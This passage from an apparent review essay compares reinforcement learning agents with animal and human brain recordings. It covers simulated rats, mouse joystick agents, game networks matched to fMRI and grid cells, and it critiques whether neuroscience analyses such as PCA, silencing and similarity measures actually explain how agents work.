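Aldarondo and colleagues also found that variability in the network's internal signals predicted how neural variability differed between behaviours. This variability made the agent more robust, in line with the minimal intervention principle, which holds that a good controller corrects only the errors that matter for the task and lets the rest vary. This finding is more informative about the agent than the match with single cells. Researchers can test it in the agent alone by changing the variability and measuring how well the agent recovers from mistakes.

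### Getting simulated rats to move like rats

The 2019 rodent, trained on reward alone, often moved unnaturally. This makes its network's activity harder to compare with a brain's, because any differences may reflect only differences in movement.

*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for training simulated animals to imitate real ones. The software converts tracked points on an animal's body into joint angles, then trains a controller with PPO, rewarding it for matching the recorded movement and penalising it for using energy. The controller's encoder compresses the next few target postures into a short list of numbers, which the team interprets as a motor intention. A decoder combines these numbers with proprioception to produce motor commands.

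On held-out recordings, the simulated rat's median error was about 7 millimetres. The team trained it on 5-second clips, but when it had to follow whole 3-hour sessions, about 83% of runs were still following the recording after two minutes.

Realistic movement doesn't guarantee realistic commands. Zhang and colleagues point out that many combinations of torques and muscle activity can produce the same movement. A rat with four paws on the ground could push its legs against one another, changing both $\tau$ and $f$ in the equation above, without moving. The energy penalty steers the controller towards solutions that use little energy, and a real rat may use different ones. The simulated rat also has motors at its joints instead of muscles. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) lists simplified muscles and sense organs among the main weaknesses of such models.

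An imitator only copies, so researchers who want to study goals have to reuse its skills in new tasks. Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder and trained new policies to supply it with intentions. Their tasks included running at a target speed and escaping from a bowl, much like two of the 2019 rodent's tasks. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* describes this kind of transfer as limited and introduces SCAMPER, a system meant to improve it.

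SCAMPER is designed for tasks in which rewards are rare and the agent has to explore for a long time to find one. From recordings of real rats, it learns two probability distributions over intentions, given the current state of the body. The motion prior mostly continues the current movement. The behaviour prior also captures how rats switch between behaviours. At each step, the policy either adjusts the motion prior's output to pursue a goal or explores by sampling from the behaviour prior. In 5-second simulations (842 for each level of random noise), sampling from the behaviour prior always produced more varied behaviour than sampling from the motion prior.

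This gives researchers an agent that moves naturally while it pursues rewards, but SCAMPER's networks have no recurrent layers and so no memory. Its designers expect other architectures to work in principle, and a researcher would need one of these to repeat the 2019 analyses of the core.

### Agents and mice with the same task

An agent can share a task with an animal without having a lifelike body. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained mice to use a joystick to move an object into a reward zone at the centre of a small arena. They trained actor-critic agents on a simulated version, restricting the agents' movements to resemble those the joystick allowed. The team, from Makino's laboratory, sorted cells and units into types and compared the results, rather than predicting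 individual cells from units.

Since only the central zone brings a reward, the value of a location depends only on how soon the reward will come:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T-t}\right]$$

where $T$ is the time of the reward. A unit counted as a value unit if its map of activity across the arena correlated with $V$ more than chance would explain. It counted as a policy unit if its preferred direction matched the agent's usual movements in the places where the unit was most active. The team tested 1,620 versions of the agent, and those that performed well had many units of both types.

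In the mice, 22.9% of cells tuned to location qualified as value cells, compared with 17.9% expected by chance. The difference from chance was larger for policy cells, which made up 17.4% of cells tuned to both location and movement, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. Both types were more common in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links sensation to action, and the team considers it the best match for the agent. The evidence for singling it out is uneven. When the team compared each of its two parts with four other areas for both types of cell, 9 of the 16 differences were significant at the 5% level.

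The experiments that changed the task are more convincing, because a coincidental resemblance between agents and mice would be unlikely to persist through both changes. When one half of the reward zone gave more reward than the other, location tuning shifted towards that half in both agents and mice. When the team disconnected the controls and moved the object at random, policy units almost vanished from the agents while value units declined moderately, and the mouse cells showed a similar pattern.

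The team also silenced value or policy units in the agents, which impaired their performance. In mice, suppressing the parietal cortex reduced success to 77.3% of normal, while suppressing two other areas had no significant effect. The experiments are not equivalent, because the team silenced selected units in the agents but suppressed a whole area in the mice, including many cells that were neither value nor policy cells.

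One of the similarities depended on a reward the researchers designed. Mice often moved the object to a corner before steering it to the centre, and many cells responded to that part of the arena. Agents developed similar tuning when the researchers gave them an extra internal reward away from the centre. An internal reward could therefore explain the mouse cells, but this doesn't show that the agents would have developed such a subgoal without it. Suhaimi and colleagues accept that similar representations "by no means prove" that the brain uses the same algorithm, since learning to predict sensory input might produce some of them too.

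### Game-playing networks and human brain scans

*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) compared three networks, layer by layer, with the brains of 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro. The people played in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The researchers then fed the same screens to networks trained on those games. They adjusted the units' activity for the slow response of blood flow and used it to predict the signal in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. They tested each prediction on a session that they had not used for fitting.

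All three networks estimate the value of each action, but they differ in memory, training and skill:

| | Baseline DQN | Ape-X | SEED | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Last four frames | Last four frames | LSTM layer | |
| Frames of training | 60 million | 800 million | 40 billion | |
| Average Breakout score | 43.1 | 469.8 | 768.4 | 69.5 |

SEED predicted brain activity best, especially in parietal and premotor cortex. Its advantage came mainly from the layer after the LSTM, while the early visual layers of all three networks performed similarly. Ape-X scored eleven times as high as the baseline on Breakout but predicted brain activity hardly any better, so skill alone doesn't produce a better match.

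The researchers also assigned each voxel to the SEED layer that predicted it best. Early layers did best in early visual cortex, and later layers became more important in parietal, premotor and prefrontal cortex. This looks like a shared hierarchy, except that primary motor cortex also tended to match SEED's early layers, even though it is close to the brain's output and those layers are furthest from the network's output.

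Several controls support the main result. The networks predicted brain activity better than the raw pixels did, and better than the players' button presses did except in a small part of motor cortex, where the presses slightly outperformed the baseline and Ape-X. The architecture without training was not enough to explain the result.

The reason SEED did best is less clear. Besides its LSTM, it had 50 times as much training as Ape-X, more units, and the reward as an extra input. Its memory may also help simply because brain scans record slow changes, and a layer that combines information over time produces slow signals. Training SEED with and without the LSTM on the same number of frames would separate some of these causes.

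The results are less informative about SEED than about the brain. The full model could use more than 18,000 units but had only about 1,700 scans to fit, so the researchers used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. A good prediction is therefore weak evidence about most of the units. SEED's hidden state was also computed from games in which a person made the choices, and its activity may be different when it plays for itself.

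### Matches that depend on the design

Sometimes a network resembles a brain because its designers wanted it to, or because of a choice they made for other reasons. The most thoroughly argued case concerns grid cells, which lie next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any corner of a triangular lattice that covers the space around it. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking position from one's own velocity, and found units that behave like grid cells. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) reports that such networks fit neural responses significantly better than hand-designed models.

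Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how reliably grid-like units emerge. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one such unit. Grid-like units appeared when the networks had to report position through a particular set of bump-shaped outputs, but not when they had to report it as a pair of ordinary coordinates. The width of the bumps determined the spacing of the grid. With a slightly different formula for the bumps, only one of 1,086 runs scored above the networks with the original formula, and two runs that differed from that one only in their random seed did not.

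A network's success at path integration therefore doesn't explain its grid-like units. Similarly, the readable code for position in ForageWorld's foraging agents depended on an extra output that the researchers added.

The dispute over grid cells continued. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained that grid-like units almost never appear unless researchers insert them by other means. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that repeated modelling and criticism have nearly converged on a core set of principles, and that grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration. But it accepts that a pattern in a trained network could result from many different choices of architecture, training or regularisation, and that testing them all is often hard.

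In comments on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a referee distinguishes two uses of a network built for path integration. If the function of grid cells is uncertain, finding them in the network under realistic biological constraints supports the idea that they serve path integration. If their function is already certain, the network can help identify the constraints that produce them. Using one network for both purposes is risky, because researchers can keep adjusting the constraints until the expected cells appear.

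Very different networks can also match a brain equally well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examined hundreds of image-recognition networks. For years, more accurate networks had also been better at predicting the responses of cells in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. On one benchmark, this trend reversed above about 70% accuracy, at which point the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the cells' responses. Networks above that level also relied on different parts of the image from those people considered important. Training networks to rely on the same parts as people improved the networks' predictions of the cells' responses.

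Haberland and colleagues ask whether game-playing agents will show the same reversal as they improve. The most skilled of their three networks was still the best match, but three are too few to establish a trend. Linsley and colleagues found that EVA-02, a 2023 image network that outperforms people at object recognition, matched the monkeys' cells no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019. The match score alone could not explain how either network recognises objects or why EVA-02 is so much more accurate.

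## Whether these analyses explain how an agent works

Researchers who find a pattern in an agent's activity usually hope that it explains something about the agent's behaviour. Suppose they claim that the virtual rodent runs by playing out a sequence of activity in its policy layers. The recordings support this claim only if four premises hold:

1. The analysis describes the activity correctly, so the units really do peak in that order.
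2. The pattern would not appear in just any network, such as an untrained one or one that only copies signals from the legs.
3. The agent uses the pattern, so disrupting the sequence would disrupt the running.
4. The description predicts what the agent will do in new conditions, such as on a steep slope.

A well-known study of a computer chip shows how far a set of mostly accurate results can be from an explanation.

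### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. They used a simulation of the chip that was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and that let them record and disable any of its 3,510 transistors. They treated the first ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, as a "behaviour", and counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

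Engineers know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the numbers in two registers (small storage locations) to an arithmetic unit that adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the analyses would lead towards this explanation.

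| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some linked to particular registers | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors that only one game needs | Transistors perform simple operations that are not specific to any game |
| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly tuned transistors | The five examples have no direct connection to the pixel's brightness |
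| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in brains | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | A mixture of real and false influences | The full wiring and the function of each region |
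| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording disabled individual transistors by forcing them to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. A researcher might conclude from the last group that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading".

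Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity better than that region's own past does alone. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

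Most of the other results are accurate descriptions, and the disabling experiment established that some transistors are necessary. The main problem is that the results are of little use for prediction. Jonas and Kording doubt that we could learn much about one game from the transistors needed for another, whereas an engineer who understands registers and adders can work out what the chip will do with any program.

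Jonas and Kording partly blame their experiments for the failure to explain how the chip works. Starting a game uses many of the chip's operations at once, so disabling a transistor can't reveal which operation it contributes to. The same experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have looked for them.

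### Are agents easier to understand than chips?

Merel and colleagues argue that the supposed failure of these methods is "partly a misdirection". Neuroscientists developed the methods to understand sensation and action in real brains, often with brain-like architectures in mind, so the methods' failure on a chip may reveal little about how they perform elsewhere. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, also considers neural networks a better test than a chip. Their units combine inputs roughly as neurons do, and many of them work in parallel.

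Jonas and Kording anticipated this objection. They accept that brains differ greatly from processors, but point out that the chip should be easier to analyse because it has one type of component, no randomness and a clear division into modules. They see little reason to expect the methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

One difference between the processor and the rodent supports the rodent study's position, though neither side mentions it. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, not in the chip's wiring, so no study of the transistors alone could find them. The rodent's skills are in its weights, so a unit that matters for a spinning jump may have acquired that role through training.

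Other problems recur in neural networks, however. Fakhar and Hilgetag followed up the microprocessor study with a network that played Space Invaders, and removing one neuron at a time still misidentified the most important one. Nearly all units in untrained recurrent networks pass a standard test for time cells. Both failures come from the reasoning rather than the hardware, because the first analysis infers a unit's importance from its removal alone and the second lacks a baseline. The reply from Merel and colleagues is therefore a good reason to test the methods on networks, but it doesn't show that they are reliable there.

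### Whether the description is correct

A model can fit neural recordings almost perfectly and still be wrong about what produced them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated recordings for testing this. The recordings are generated from an artificial network trained on a task, which gives researchers full access to the rule for how its activity changes over time. A second model then has to recover that rule from the recordings.

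Their simplest example is a memory for one bit, in which the output has to match the sign of the latest input pulse. A system can do this with two stable states, where a strong enough pulse pushes the activity from one to the other. The second model can go wrong in several ways:

- It can miss part of the activity, for example by capturing the switch from 0 to 1 but not the switch back.
- It can invent features, such as an extra resting state that the real system lacks.
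- If it has to guess the inputs as well, it can choose inputs that reproduce the activity without learning any internal rule.

The usual safeguard is to test a model on recordings that were not used to fit it. But Versteeg and colleagues cite evidence that models with invented features often do better on this test than models without them, so the best-fitting model could be the wrong explanation.

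Neuroscientists rarely record everything a brain area receives, so they have to guess the rest, which is a serious problem. In an agent, researchers can record every input and supply it to the model. A model of the rodent's rotating activity should include these recorded inputs, because much of the rhythm may come from the legs.

### Simple features hide complex ones

A description can also be accurate but leave out something important. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, $A$. The hard feature depended on whether the sum of four others was odd or even:

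$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the output each feature explained. If $\phi$ is the layer's activity after subtraction of its mean, and $Wf$ is the best linear prediction of that activity from the feature $f$, the share explained is

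$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wf - \phi\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

(This $W$ is a set of fitted weights, not the input of the same name.) Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network used each in the same way, to produce one output.

This distorts several analyses that researchers have applied to agents. On a plot of the top two principal components, the activity splits into two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature is not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Exceeding chance on the hard feature required at least four components. Training a network on more easy features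 pushed the hard feature into even later components.

Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard features sometimes looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy features.

### Why the hard feature takes up less room

The gap comes partly from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the activity keeps growing long after they have learned it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

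The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. Take XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might have a unit for "at least one input is 1" (OR) and another for "both are 1" (AND), and subtract the second from the first. A different network might have a unit for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1", and add them. Their two units would have these activities:

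| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR and AND | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only first and only second | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both networks compute XOR correctly, but the first represents the inputs 01 and 10 identically, while the second does so for 00 and 11. Their CKA over the four possible inputs is only 0.20, yet each has a CKA of 0.63 with a network that only copies its two inputs. A researcher who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that each XOR network works more like the copying network than like the other XOR network.

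When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared. This analysis requires knowing which inputs matter, and researchers usually don't know this for a brain or a complex agent.

### What this means for the rodent

The bias isn't universal. Some image networks with shortcut connections between layers were biased towards shape over colour, even though shape was harder to learn. One common training method combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. The networks were trained on correct answers rather than rewards, so the size of any bias in reinforcement learning agents is uncertain.

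Still, the rodent analyses rely heavily on variance. Merel and colleagues looked for rotations in only the first six principal components of each layer, and running probably dominates those components because it is rhythmic and frequent. The two taps are only 0.8 seconds apart, and Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of examples accounted for less of the activity than equally difficult features present in 50%. A signal for the time since the first tap could therefore be missing from the leading components and still determine when the rodent taps again.

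Using a measure that ignores variance creates another problem, because it gives every dimension equal weight. In the two-feature network, only two dimensions of the last layer can affect the output, so such a measure would fill the analysis with activity that is irrelevant to behaviour. A decoder for a particular variable can find a weak signal, but the researcher has to think of that variable first.

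Lampinen and colleagues also consider whether "bias" is the wrong word, since the difference in variance has real effects. For example, a smaller disturbance is enough to change the network's answer about the hard feature. They sympathise with this objection but argue that researchers will still draw biased conclusions if they treat variance as importance. They do not dismiss representation analysis, because the easy features it finds do affect behaviour, but a complete account is harder to achieve.

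Homomorphic encryption illustrates the worst case for decoding. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so an observer can't read the intermediate results that the computation uses. It is generally too slow for practical use, and a trained agent is very unlikely to work this way. But it shows that a system can compute with information that no simple decoder can find.

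### Recovering what the designers already knew

To satisfy the second premise, researchers have to compare the agent with networks that lack the property that supposedly explains the result. An untrained network shows what the architecture produces by itself, and a network trained for another purpose shows what any training would produce. Merel and colleagues instead checked whether their analyses would recover the known roles of core and policy "without prior knowledge", and concluded that the analyses did.

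This is a weak test because the researchers knew the answer when they chose the analyses and interpreted the results. Lindsay warns that such knowledge can lead researchers to an answer they then credit to the method. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) describes a related problem, in which circular reasoning presents existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that it has affected more than 3,000 studies.

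The analyses also tested the core's role only indirectly. All eight descriptions in the similarity analysis concerned the body and its movements, not value or reward. The evidence linking the core to value is that its activity changed slowly, differed between tasks and showed rotations as the agent approached a reward. A layer that receives information about the surroundings but doesn't directly control the joints might well show all three, whatever its training objective.

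A simple calculation shows how little a pass is worth in such a case. Suppose a sound method would pass 95% of the time, and a method that detects only how close a layer is to the muscles would pass 80% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that the method is sound by

$$\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.2$$

while failing multiplies them by $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the check was worth running. If the core had closely matched actuator forces and the policy had not, the methods would have been in serious doubt.

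A harder version would keep the wiring the same and vary the training. In some agents, policy errors could also train the core. In others, the core could learn to predict the next camera image instead of value. Analysts would then try to identify from unlabeled recordings how each agent was trained. This would test whether the methods detect the training objective or only the layer's position in the network.

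Lindsay would go further and test the methods on networks whose workings nobody knows. Finding an unexpected mechanism is stronger evidence for a method than recovering a familiar one, as long as later experiments confirm the finding. Lindsay and David Bau argued for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). According to its abstract, the tests would be informative about networks and brains, but most importantly about the methods themselves.

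### Finding a cause is not finding every cause

Researchers can use silencing and steering to test whether an agent uses a pattern, but they have to choose what to silence or steer. They often choose the units that respond most strongly, as Merel and colleagues did. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which strong selectivity mattered much less than neuroscientists tend to assume and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

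Variance is also a poor guide to a feature's effect on behaviour. In the two-feature network, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average activity with a feature present and with it absent. By adding or subtracting multiples of this difference, they could reverse all of the network's answers about either feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change in activity, so a weak signal can have a large effect on behaviour.

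Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the explanation is complete. If researchers choose their targets with PCA, regression or clustering, they won't test any features those methods miss. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the chosen one look like the only cause. The Sokoban experiments, for example, are good evidence that the agent's plan affects its route, but other mechanisms could also affect the route when nobody intervenes.

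### Predicting behaviour

Lindsay proposes four grades for the result of applying a method to a network. The lowest is for results that are empty or impossible to interpret. The second is for results that offer some intuition but suggest no clear experiment, and the third is for results that do suggest one. The highest is for results that lead to an experiment that confirms them. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every outcome, so that researchers don't report only their successes.

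By this standard, the rodent's rotations reach the third grade at best. They suggest experiments, such as disturbing the policy's activity mid-stride, but Merel and colleagues don't report any that test the rotations themselves. The plan decoders in Sokoban reach the highest grade, because editing the plan sent the agent along the route the researchers had chosen.

Under the fourth premise, an explanation should also hold in conditions unlike those of the original recordings. If the rodent's policy contains a reusable running sequence, a new core trained on a fifth task should be able to make the rodent run without any change to the policy layers.

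### The case for studying behaviour first

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that if neuroscience methods can't explain deep reinforcement learning agents, they will be of limited use for understanding brains. Brains are at least as complex as these agents, and researchers can record everything an agent does and everything that happens inside it. The group therefore rejects the idea that the agents are too complex for these methods.

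The argument is persuasive for general methods such as decoding and PCA, but weaker for methods that rely on a property that brains have and agents lack. It also holds in only one direction, because a method that succeeds on an agent may still fail on a brain, where recordings are incomplete and inputs are unknown. Lindsay has nevertheless suggested studying brains and AI systems in one field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most.

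Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that researchers should begin with behaviour. Their foraging agents show why reward scores are not enough. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 training updates, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water and make many more tools. The reward curve only partly reflected these changes.

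In another experiment, the researchers let the agents see only what was ahead of them. These agents ended up with similar rewards to the others, but they explored further early in training and often searched small areas more thoroughly. Anyone comparing the two networks' activity without knowing this might have mistaken a difference in behaviour for a difference in how the networks represent the world.

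Lampinen and colleagues make a similar recommendation because of the problem of hidden features. With a full list of what a system can do, researchers can see which abilities the known features don't explain. In the two-feature network, a researcher who had found only the easy feature would notice that it left half of the answers unexplained, and would keep looking.

Behaviour alone can't show which mechanism an agent uses, because different mechanisms can produce the same actions, as with the two XOR networks. It is mainly useful for establishing what the mechanism has to explain.

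### Small agents and few training runs

Most of the agents in this research are small. The rodent, the foraging agent and the robot arm's controller have between 128 and 512 units in each recurrent layer. The foraging agent isn't oversized for its task, since a version with 64 units did much worse. But its grid is the largest the software allows. Most of the other agents act in simulated bodies, mazes or video games.

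Some studies have used larger agents. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied in 2025 has 6,144 recurrent units, but its board-like layout makes it unusually easy to inspect, because researchers know where to look for a plan about a particular square. Haberland and colleagues used a still larger network in their 2026 brain-scan study, but mainly to predict brain activity, not to explain how the network plays.

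The bias towards simple features is likely to be worse in larger agents. An agent with more abilities has more easy features to represent, and in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, each added easy feature pushed the hard feature further down the ranking of principal components. Six components may therefore capture much of a galloping rodent's behaviour but very little of a more versatile agent's.

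The number of training runs limits the conclusions in another way. Suppose a pattern appears in every one of $n$ independent runs. At the 5% level, the results still can't rule out that it appears in as few as

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

of all possible runs. For two runs, the number in which Merel and colleagues silenced units, this is 22%. For the five runs behind the foraging agents' training curves it is 55%, and for 20 runs it is 86%. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* tested its explanation on this larger scale, by silencing each functional group of units in 20 trained networks. With small agents, repeating a silencing experiment across 20 runs is affordable, and it would show whether the division of labour between the rodent's core and policy is typical of such agents or peculiar to two of them.
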